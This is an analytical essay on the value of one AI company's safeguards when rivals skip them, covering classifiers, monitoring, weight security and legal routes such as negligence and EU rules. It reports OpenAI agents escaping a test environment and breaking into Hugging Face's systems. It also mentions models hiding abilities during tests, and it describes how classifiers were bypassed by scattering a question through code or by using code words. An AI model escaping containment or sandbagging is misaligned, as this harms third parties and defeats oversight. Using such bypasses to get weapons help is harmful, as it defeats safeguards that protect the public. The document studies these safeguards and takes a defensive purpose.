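# The value of unilateral AI safeguards beyond their direct risk reduction

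## What can a safeguard be worth when rivals skip it?

A unilateral AI safeguard is a protective measure that one AI company adopts whether or not its rivals do the same. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from helping with biological weapons and a limit on what AI agents can access while the company tests them. Such measures cost money, take time and sometimes drive customers away. When a rival offers a similar model without them, some of the harm they block happens through the rival's model instead, so they seem to achieve very little. The case for adopting them anyway is largely that competitors may copy them and regulators may learn from them.

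The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 many of them have published safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework. All twelve describe safeguards for models in public use. Nine define capability thresholds, which are levels of skill, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the company promises stronger protection. Eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),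 and they differ a good deal in where they set thresholds and how much they promise.

Anthropic's framework led it to develop a safeguard called classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic (2026) says it developed them mainly to keep people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It turned on the package of protections that includes them in May 2025, though nothing obliged its rivals to do the same.

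### Why careful companies may still cut corners

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked why companies that would prefer to be careful might fail to be. Most industries make reasonably safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose penalties. The three authors, all then at OpenAI, argued that these pressures are weaker in AI because buyers can't easily tell how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on people who didn't buy the product, and a big enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

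Competition makes this worse. If releasing a new system first is worth more than releasing it second, a company that trims its safety testing gains speed and pushes its rivals down the ranking, which gives them a reason to trim theirs. They may all end up in the same order as before, with riskier products. Askell and colleagues classed this race to the bottom as a collective action problem, because everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, yet each company believes it would gain by defecting. "Cooperating" here means only maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies can still compete as hard as they like on everything else.

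The paper reduces the choice to an inequality. Let *p* be the probability, in one company's estimate, that its rival will cooperate. Let *a* be the company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* its payoff if it cooperates alone, *c* its payoff if it alone cuts corners, and *d* its payoff if both do. Cooperation is rational when

*p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d*

Anything that raises *p*, *a* or *b* therefore helps, as does anything that lowers *c* or *d*.

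Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 4, *b* = 0 and *d* = 2. If the payoff from cutting corners against a careful rival is 3, cooperation is the better choice whenever *p* is above two thirds, so a company that trusts its rival enough will cooperate. If that payoff is 5, no level of trust is enough, and someone has to change the payoffs, for example by making safeguards cheaper or by punishing companies that go without them. A company that moves first might help in either case, because its conduct can raise other companies' trust and its engineering or evidence can change the payoff from cutting corners.

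The model is somewhat pessimistic by design. Askell and colleagues assumed at least a moderate advantage to being first, though they conceded that late entrants to a market often do better. They treated companies as interested only in profit, though they did not believe this. They also modeled a single round of play, although real companies interact repeatedly and can reward or punish one another. Askell and colleagues argued that safety has not collapsed among drug makers, who also race to market, because regulation, liability and market forces have raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. They left open whether AI developers face a severe version of the problem.

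### Where the blocked harm goes

A safeguard's direct risk reduction is how much it lowers expected harm, assuming other developers don't change their behavior. For misuse, this can be much smaller than the harm the company blocks on its own model because of displacement, the share of blocked harm that happens anyway through another developer's model.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes something close to a natural experiment. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators then found matching hashtags and memes on several platforms, but none of this content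 seemed to come from OpenAI's models. An account on the art site Pixiv had labelled most of its anti-Takaichi cartoons as AI-generated, so another company's model probably produced some of the campaign's content.

The refusal did not stop the activity, but it is harder to tell how much of the harm still occurred. The campaign drew little attention. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most successful meme that investigators found on Pixiv had 108. ChatGPT's help might have made the campaign more effective, but OpenAI's wider comparison of cases gives some reason to doubt this, since the popularity of the accounts that posted the material seemed to matter more than the use of AI to write it.

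Marginal risk, the counterpart of displacement, is the risk that a developer's model adds, given the models that others already offer. The term entered the AI debate with a broader baseline. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk models with freely available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) add beyond existing technologies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses marginal risk similarly in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) to identify the dangers that safety frameworks should cover, which are those where existing tools would not serve just as well as a new model.

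A rival's model is a more contentious baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, remarked that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers, though several AI companies' frameworks had by then left room for a comparable argument. They also set out what would have to be true for misuse to move in full from one model to another:

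- The would-be misuser has to know that the less guarded model exists and can do the job.
- Switching to it has to be easy.
- The two models together must offer nothing that the unguarded one doesn't offer alone.

Switching often looks easy. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of malicious users who work with several AI models. But in one of its examples, an influence operation of likely Russian origin used ChatGPT to write prompts that it seems to have meant for other companies' video models. When misusers combine models like this, one developer's refusal can take away something that the others don't replace. Full displacement is therefore an extreme case, and the share displaced will vary with the task and the person attempting it.

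Theft of model weights probably works much like misuse. A thief who wants a dangerous capability and doesn't care whose model provides it can target the company that protects an equally capable model least well.

By contrast, a safeguard against accidents inside a company keeps its full effect even if every other developer does nothing, because preventing an accident doesn't turn away a customer who could then go to a competitor. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as one reason for strengthening the company's monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards through every stage of training. These safeguards don't prevent accidents at other developers, which are a real part of the total. LawAI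 (2026), a legal research institute, noted that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious containment failures of their own at around the same time.

Harm to ordinary users falls somewhere in between. Williams and colleagues pointed out that harms such as bad medical advice and damage to users' mental health grow with the number of people exposed. One company's improvement therefore protects its own users whatever its rivals do, though some harm could still shift to rivals' products if the more careful product annoys people into leaving.

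A safeguard against the most extreme accidents removes less risk when rivals' models are also dangerous, because a catastrophe that engulfs everyone can only happen once. Williams and colleagues gave the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control over AI. A second such model would roughly double the chance, so a developer that makes its own model safe removes almost a full percentage point. If rivals' models together carried a 50% chance, and the risks were independent, making the 1% model safe would remove only half a point.

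### Three companies and a hundred units of harm

In a hypothetical example, misuse of three companies' models is expected to cause 100 units of harm, 40 through company A's model and 30 each through B's and C's. A introduces a safeguard that blocks 90% of the harm through its own model, or 36 units. Three quarters of that harm, 27 units, moves to B's and C's models, so the direct risk reduction is 9 units.

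Calculating the marginal risk gives the same figure. If A withdrew its model, 30 of its 40 units would occur elsewhere, so the model adds only 10 units to the world's total. The safeguard removes 90% of those 10, or 9 units.

If B and C also adopt the safeguard, people whom one company refuses have no unguarded model left to try, and the full 90 units disappear. The table shows the steps, assuming that three quarters of the blocked harm moves to unguarded models as long as at least one company has not adopted the safeguard.

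| Companies with the safeguard | Harm blocked on their models | Harm that moves elsewhere | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| A and B | 63 | 47.25 | 15.75 |
| A, B and C | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Universal adoption is worth 81 units more than adoption by A alone. Suppose that A's decision raises the chance that both others adopt by 20 percentage points. The expected gain from that increase is 0.2 × 81 = 16.2 units. This is the safeguard's indirect value, the benefit that comes from changing what others do or know, or when things happen. Adding the direct gain of 9 units brings the total to 25.2 units, so counting only the direct gain would miss almost two thirds of the safeguard's value.

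The result depends heavily on whether the last company adopts. If A's example persuades B but not C, the extra gain is 6.75 units, and a 20% chance of that is worth only 1.35. An open-weight model can also reduce the gain, because anyone can download it and run it without the developer's filters. Suppose one such model is good enough that three quarters of the blocked harm still happens through it after A, B and C have all adopted. Universal adoption then prevents 22.5 units of harm instead of 90, and the indirect value of A's move drops from 16.2 to 2.7. This could happen with some kinds of misuse. The user behind the Takaichi campaign described colleagues who ran DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm the claim.

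For accidents inside the companies, the proportions reverse, and most of a safeguard's value is direct. If A, B and C again account for 40, 30 and 30 units of harm, and the safeguard again prevents 90% of it, A's safeguard prevents 36 units even if the others skip it. Adoption by the other two would prevent another 54, so raising the chance of that by 20 percentage points is worth 10.8 units. The indirect value is still considerable, but A has ample reason to act without it. The indirect arguments therefore matter most for misuse safeguards, where a company acting alone achieves least, and they matter there only if nearly every comparable model ends up with the protection.

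The 20 points are an assumption, and all the indirect effects in the example scale with them. Askell and colleagues noted that when companies move in turn, the incentive to cooperate depends on how likely a rival is to cooperate if the first company did, and how likely it is to defect if the first company defected. In those terms, the 20 points are the gap between a rival's chance of adopting the safeguard if A adopts it and its chance if A does not. The gap may be close to zero if rivals have already decided. It could even be negative if they see A's caution as a chance to win its customers.

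### How one company's safeguard might reach the others

A's decision could widen that gap or otherwise lower the total harm in at least five ways. A company that runs a safeguard in a real product can show others that it is feasible and roughly what it costs. As more companies adopt it, a regulator or court may begin to treat it as good practice, expected of every competent company in the field. Norms can shift among staff, customers and competitors, so that omitting the safeguard becomes embarrassing and companies compete to strengthen their protections, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. Experience with the safeguard also provides evidence for regulation, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's framework, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had hoped lawmakers would take companies' voluntary practices as a "floor". Finally, a safeguard that delays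 a dangerous capability or its release can give other people time to prepare.

The main objection is that a company that adopts a safeguard may lose its lead in capability to rivals that skip it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

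## What does one company's use of a safeguard prove about feasibility?

Calling a safeguard "feasible" can mean that someone can build it, that it can run on all of a product's traffic, that a company can afford it, or that it stops the harm it targets. These are separate claims, but people can easily mistake evidence for one for evidence for another. For example, a company could run a cheap filter on every conversation for years and stop almost nobody from causing that harm.

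One of the best-documented cases in AI is the package of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Half of the package is meant to keep people from using the model to make weapons, and the other half to keep thieves from taking the model's weights. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 was capable enough to need either half. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company acted early so that it could test and refine the protections before they became necessary.

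### How the classifiers screen for weapons content

The main barrier to misuse is a set of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the method a few months before Anthropic put it into a product. The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The list for chemical weapons, for instance, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers for each category. The researchers then create more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Finally, they train other language models on the examples to tell permitted from forbidden content.

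One of the resulting classifiers reads the user's prompt and can block it before the model answers. Another reads the answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If *t₁ … tₖ* are the tokens so far, and *y* = 1 means that the complete answer would be harmful, the classifier estimates

*P*(*y* = 1 | *t₁ … tₖ*)

and cuts the answer off once this probability passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users, so a figure for how well a classifier resists attack means little without its refusal rate.

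The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't check the answers, so getting one answer past the classifiers is of little use. When Anthropic first activated ASL-3, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

### What the classifiers cost and how well they hold up

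Sharma and colleagues tested two main systems. The first was a prototype that they invited outsiders to attack, with bounties of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None of their 113 reports answered all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which would have made it useless as a product.

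The second system was far more practical. It added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but it did not go through the same human testing. The paper's best evidence that classifiers work therefore came from a different system than its evidence that they are practical to run.

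Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledged in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the costs of the 2025 system had limited its viability. They had also found two ways around its classifiers. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through a long piece of code and have the model reassemble it, or could get the model to use code words in its answer, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and the answer together. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

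They then reduced the compute needed by checking in two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The model computes this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

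| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The fall in computing overhead is the clearest result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at about 1% if applied to traffic on Claude Opus 4. Refusals fell by about a third from the previous generation in the table, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, but that compares the final system with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper.

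The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also fairly thin. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four serious weaknesses. If attempts were independent, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues reported no universal jailbreak against the final system, but experts working outside the bounty program found some against the two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

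Anthropic's use of ASL-3 therefore shows that a company can build these classifiers and run them at full scale, including on the partner platforms that sell its models. The cost also looks bearable. Anthropic called it "reasonable" in February 2026, without giving a monetary figure, and later versions add little overhead. Wrongful refusals are more common on chemistry questions than on everyday ones, so the average rate understates the burden on people who ask about chemistry. Vetted organizations can apply to Anthropic for exemptions, but this creates another process to run.

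Whether the classifiers reduce real-world harm is much less certain. Tests with hired attackers measure how hard the classifiers are to get past, but not how many people would have built a weapon without them. More than nine months after the activation, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high in the first place.

### A more expensive safeguard at OpenAI

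Other safeguards may need much more computing power than classifiers for weapons questions. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring of AI systems inside the company used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, though this varied widely between tasks. The monitoring covers training and testing in which capable models use tools, as well as all tool use by OpenAI's Astra model. A spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power monitoring customers would take.

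OpenAI's system also works in stages. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning. They look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. The system pages staff about the most serious alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

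The 20% is close to the overhead of the 2025 classifiers, and Anthropic's researchers greatly reduced that overhead within a year. OpenAI may also find savings, but probably not on that scale, because its system already relies on internal detectors that need little compute, and much of Anthropic's saving came from that design. OpenAI's monitors also have a harder task, because they must determine whether a long series of actions was allowed, while a weapons classifier has to detect a narrow subject in a conversation.

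Besides using computing power for monitoring, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly, which it said had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. A significant number of tasks were still on hold in August. The company published no detection rates with its estimate of monitoring's computing overhead. A rival could learn from the estimate that a leading developer was willing to accept an overhead of about 20%, but not how much protection the monitoring provides.

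### What the adopter itself gains

A public safety target can change how the company that sets it behaves, even if no rival notices. Karnofsky argued that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like its framework. The pressure to meet the target led researchers to prioritize the classifiers, but he thought much of the benefit came from getting the rest of the company to cooperate.

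Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's production systems and keep them working as both changed. Other staff had to keep running costs down, deal with customers whose legitimate requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption and make sure partner platforms ran the same protections. These jobs belonged to teams with different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. The framework gave them a shared goal, and the executive in charge of it, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, met regularly with people across the company to coordinate the work. Karnofsky thought that without this, only some people would have prioritized preventing jailbreaks, and the model would have been poorly protected because so many things had to go right.

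Publishing a report on the protections helped too. When staff considered changing a classifier or granting an exemption, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the decision in the next update. This discouraged changes that added risk, though it didn't forbid them.

Karnofsky was still "pretty uncertain" that resistance to jailbreaks on these topics had been worth the energy and priority it received. He asked whether moderate protection on a wider range of subjects would have been better. If so, the target may have been a good way to get the company to act but still the wrong one to set. Karnofsky worked on the framework, so his account may be biased, and nobody can compare it with an Anthropic that never had one. His doubt about whether the effort was worthwhile is easier to trust because it counts against a project he helped create.

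### Honda's engine and the limits Detroit called impossible

The American car industry is a test case for whether a working example can defeat a claim of impossibility. In 1970, Congress required cars from the 1975 model year onward to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models, and required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides from the 1976 model year. According to Honda's company history, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler argued that this was impossible.

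Honda had been working on the problem since the 1960s. *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980) explains that the problem was hard because the conditions that burn off carbon monoxide and leftover fuel tend to produce more nitrogen oxides. Honda solved this by adding a small chamber around the spark plug. This chamber received a fuel-rich mixture, about four parts air to one part fuel, while the main cylinder received a thin one of about 20 to one. The spark lit the rich mixture, which lit the rest. The slow burn that followed kept peak temperatures low enough to limit nitrogen oxides and gave the remaining fuel time to burn.

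Honda designed, tested and mass-produced its CVCC engine between 1968 and 1972 without government or other outside help. Time's *Honda Comes Clean* reported that the engine was the first to pass all of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) emissions tests for 1975, and that Honda dropped its request for a one-year delay. Detroit's engineers objected that the engine would use too much fuel, lack power, be expensive to adopt and might not work in large V-8s. Abernathy and Ronan wrote that tests by the EPA, Honda and others disproved these objections.

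Honda's evidence was stronger than Anthropic's in that a government agency could run the engine, measure the exhaust in grams per mile and compare the result with a legal limit. There is no comparable measure of how much an AI safeguard reduces the chance of a biological attack, so it is much harder for a company to show by example that its safeguard works.

Carmakers still got another year to meet the limits after Honda's demonstration. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, granted it after a court had questioned the agency's refusal to delay, and he hoped that they would use the year to explore other techniques. Time listed Honda's engine among the most promising, but American companies mostly chose the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine. General Motors had said in 1973 that fitting catalysts to its 1975 models was out of the question, according to a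 piece in the Congressional Record, but it then put them in 85% of its cars. Honda's engine eventually fell behind as the limits tightened further, Curbside Classic notes.

Honda showed that the 1975 limits were achievable and that its competitors' claims about them were unreliable. The extent of Honda's influence on those competitors is harder to establish, because they were already under legal pressure to make cleaner cars.

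Honda also had a commercial motive that AI companies often lack. It was a small carmaker that needed an innovation to compete with Toyota and Nissan, and it wanted a design it could license to the world's largest manufacturers. The engine also saved fuel, so it appealed to buyers who didn't care about smog. Honda's output of passenger cars more than tripled between 1972 and 1977, which Abernathy and Ronan credited to the engine. A weapons classifier gives the typical customer no such advantage. Even after a perfect demonstration of one, a rival may be convinced that it could adopt the safeguard and still be unwilling to.

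### What other companies can learn from it

A poorer company may not be able to repeat a rich one's success. The classifiers' computing cost grows with use, so an overhead of 1% should be about as easy for a small developer to bear as for a large one. But the costs of doing the research, running a bounty program, watching for new jailbreaks and vetting customers who want exemptions don't shrink with the business. The cheapest version of the classifiers also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents its model usually won't have.

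The method transfers even less well to open-weight models. According to Anthropic's standard, a model may be unable to pass the required attack tests if its developer releases the weights.

Rivals also need to know how a safeguard works. If a company keeps its method secret, they may learn that a solution exists, but they still have to find it. Anthropic's researchers published a good deal, including how they generated the training examples, how they trained the probe and which attacks had succeeded. Sharma and colleagues left out some details to protect the system, but they told the people attacking their prototype how it was built, and it still held up well. This suggests that a company can share a design without making the safeguard easy to break. OpenAI's August announcement was less useful to an imitator because it only outlined the monitoring system, though the company promised more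 details.

### What one company cannot do alone

The half of ASL-3 that protects against theft shows how far a company can get by itself and where it may need help. It includes more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are very large, this gives security staff a better chance of noticing a theft. Another control requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Many of the controls were already established practice at other security-conscious organizations. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked on security or related jobs.

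The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists and ordinary corporate spies, but not governments that specifically target Anthropic. On 14 May 2025, about a week before the activation, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders too. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Meeting the standard was a real achievement, but Anthropic had just made it easier. Karnofsky conceded that there had been confusion about what the standard meant. Under one reading it was achievable but not very ambitious, and a more ambitious reading put it out of reach.

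Stopping attacks by the most capable governments is harder. The research organization RAND has defined a scale of security levels for AI companies. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

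Karnofsky's version of the argument was more about what Anthropic would have to give up. The company's leaders thought models might reach the relevant danger levels within two years. He saw no plausible way to have such strong protection ready by then unless Anthropic paused development, possibly for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. He didn't think slowing down like this would be a good idea for Anthropic.

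RAND judges that nobody can currently reach SL5, while Karnofsky thinks Anthropic could get close only by slowing down more than it should. Detroit's experience is a reason to be wary when a company says it can't meet a standard, since the company may just not want to pay for it. RAND is more credible on this than an AI company because it doesn't sell AI models. If RAND is right, a company that tries to reach SL5 and publishes where it fell short could still be useful by showing governments which parts they would have to take on.

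## When does one company's practice become expected of all?

Companies don't have to adopt a safeguard just because it works at another company. It usually becomes expected in stages, as other people learn that it exists, someone documents what it costs and how well it works, and then a court, regulator or standards body endorses it. After that, a company without it has to explain why. Anthropic's weapons classifiers are partway through this process. Their design and computing cost have been published, but their effect on real-world harm hasn't been proven.

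Legal systems differ most over what endorsement a practice needs before it is expected of every company. A US court can hold a company to a precaution that few of its competitors take. British safety inspectors wait for their agency to evaluate the precaution first. The EU's rules for advanced AI refer to the "state of the art", which one company might be able to advance by itself.

### Two tugs without working radios

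In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia, each towing three barges of coal north. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank. The US government broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and the owners of the lost coal argued that the tugs should have had radios to receive them. Each tug's master had his own radio aboard, but neither worked properly.

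The evidence was unusually good, because four other tugs with similar loads had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater before the storm. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), heard from three of their masters and concluded that they had stopped because of radio reports. The master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have done the same. Coxe held that the tugs' owner had a duty to supply working radios, largely because radios were common. One captain had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs carried them.

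In *The T.J. Hooper*, the appeal court reached the same result by different reasoning. Judge Learned Hand (1932) found that only one shipping line equipped its own tugs with radios, while the others relied on their crews to supply them. Most tugs therefore seem to have had a radio, but hardly any owners took responsibility for it.

Hand did not accept this as an excuse. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges could not easily escape bad weather. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must decide what care requires. He added that some precautions are so important that a company must take them even if nobody else does. He did not need to go that far in this case because some owners or masters had thought radios necessary, so the court could say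 that "they were right, and the others too slack".

A single adopter can therefore make a plaintiff's job much easier, because without one the plaintiff has to persuade a court that an entire industry is careless. Plaintiffs sometimes succeed even then. In 1974, Washington's Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for failing to give a patient under 40 a routine glaucoma test, although their profession did not expect one. But in a 1996 boatbuilding case, a federal appeals court cautioned against finding that a whole trade has lagged without good reason. Courts that follow Hand generally treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, which leaves room for argument on both sides.

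In a 1947 case about another sunken barge, Hand reduced the question to an inequality. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*

The first company to adopt a precaution can show that *B* is lower than its competitors claim. It may also produce evidence about how many accidents the precaution prevents, although that evidence may never be very good for rare disasters.

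Causation was easier to prove in the tug case than it would be in many AI cases. The coal owners had to show that working radios would have saved their cargo, and the masters' testimony largely established this. If a criminal used a poorly guarded AI model to cause harm, its developer could argue that the criminal would otherwise have used another company's model, so displacement could help a company that lacks the safeguard defend itself. This defense is much weaker when a company's own AI agents do the damage.

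Courts are also slow. The tugs' owner lost its appeal more than four years after the storm, whereas Anthropic's researchers overhauled their classifiers within about a year.

### How British inspectors recognize good practice

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces a duty to keep risks at work "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that this means weighing a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to control it. A company must take a precaution unless these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

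In Hand's terms, the law may require a precaution even when *B* is larger than *P* × *L*. Suppose a measure costs £3 million and prevents an expected £2 million of harm. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but HSE might still insist on it, especially if the risk was large to begin with.

Inspectors can usually avoid this calculation by comparing a company's precautions with "good practice", which HSE defines as standards it has recognized as satisfying the law. According to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), these standards can come from HSE's own codes and guidance, from standards bodies or from trade associations. An unwritten practice can also qualify if it is firmly established in an industry. Before recognizing a practice, HSE considers whether it is feasible, what it costs, how well it controls the risk and whether its scope is clear. HSE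 prefers measures that remove a hazard or control it at the source over procedures that people must remember to follow. By that logic, cutting an AI test environment off from the internet would be better than asking staff to watch for escapes.

Once a practice is recognised, companies that want to do something else must show that their alternative is at least as effective. The approved codes have extra legal force. If HSE prosecutes a company that ignored the relevant code, the court will find the company at fault unless the company shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

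"Best practice" usually means something more demanding than the legal minimum. HSE calls it a fallacy that a high standard becomes compulsory because a few employers have adopted it. Those employers may want to be the best at what they do, or may have made a deal with their staff. Inspectors should not enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated and recognized it, and a company that set itself a higher standard may go back to the accepted one. Under this approach, one shipping line's use of radios would not have determined what the other lines owed their customers.

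The first company to adopt a safeguard can have some influence even before HSE recognizes the safeguard as good practice. HSE accepts that good practice changes as technology improves, costs fall and people learn more about a hazard. It suggests that designers of new plants compare their work with the safety achieved by "best practice" designs. When a technology is too new to have its own good practice, companies must apply whatever existing practice fits and then consider what more they can do. HSE presumes that they will take the extra precautions unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

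Much of frontier AI would fall into that last category. A regulator that worked like HSE could ask a developer why it lacked a rival's safeguard, but it would have to assess the safeguard on its merits.

### What "state of the art" means in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with weapons or a loss of human control. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means.

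The Code's vocabulary differs from HSE's. Its glossary defines "best practice" as what the developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time. "State of the art" means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. The Code sometimes requires developers to do more than best practice, which is already more than British inspectors can normally demand.

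The Code turns one company's practice into an expectation for all mainly in risk assessment. Companies that sign it commit to using at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate their models and estimate the risks, but their safeguards have to be "appropriate", which includes withstanding people's attempts to get around them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the Code, likewise commits the company to "state-of-the-art evaluations" but "appropriate safety mitigations".

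One developer could raise the standard for testing fairly directly. If it publishes a better way to detect a model that hides its abilities during tests, that method could count as state of the art even if no other company uses it. The European Commission's AI Office could then ask other developers why they rely on something weaker.

A better filter or containment system would have a less direct effect. The AI Office would have to argue that older safeguards are no longer appropriate once a stronger one is available at a bearable cost. The Code gives this argument some support, because its signatories accept that a method that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently advances the state of the art and deserves consideration for wider use.

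Safety frameworks have already become an expected practice. METR proposed the idea as "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic adopted the first in 2023. Under the Code, every signatory is now expected to have one. OpenAI credits METR's proposal, along with "industry best practices", in the document it wrote to satisfy European and Californian law.

A specific safeguard would probably be harder to establish this way. A developer can object that a rival's method is unproven or suits only the rival's models, and the Code's definition doesn't settle how much evidence a method needs before it counts as state of the art.

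### The first lawsuits against AI developers

Lawyers have written little about how these routes apply to AI developers. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), an essay by a law professor, is one exception. Arbel argues that rewarding companies for safety can establish best practices as a standard of "reasonable care", which regulators could then point to in negligence law. But Arbel thinks AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt. Many safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is, which makes it hard to say what a careful company would do differently.

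As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have held an AI developer liable for lacking a safeguard that a rival had adopted. The closest major case is probably the suit that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

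That sounds like negligence, but Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In his opening argument, he compares OpenAI's conduct mainly with its own promises. He alleges that the company broke its internal policies, misled the public about its monitoring, and left its experimental models without the protections it builds into released ones.

California wants OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A court order to change its practices could matter more to other developers than the money. If a judge told OpenAI to isolate its tests in a particular way, the order would bind only OpenAI, but its rivals would know what a court considered adequate.

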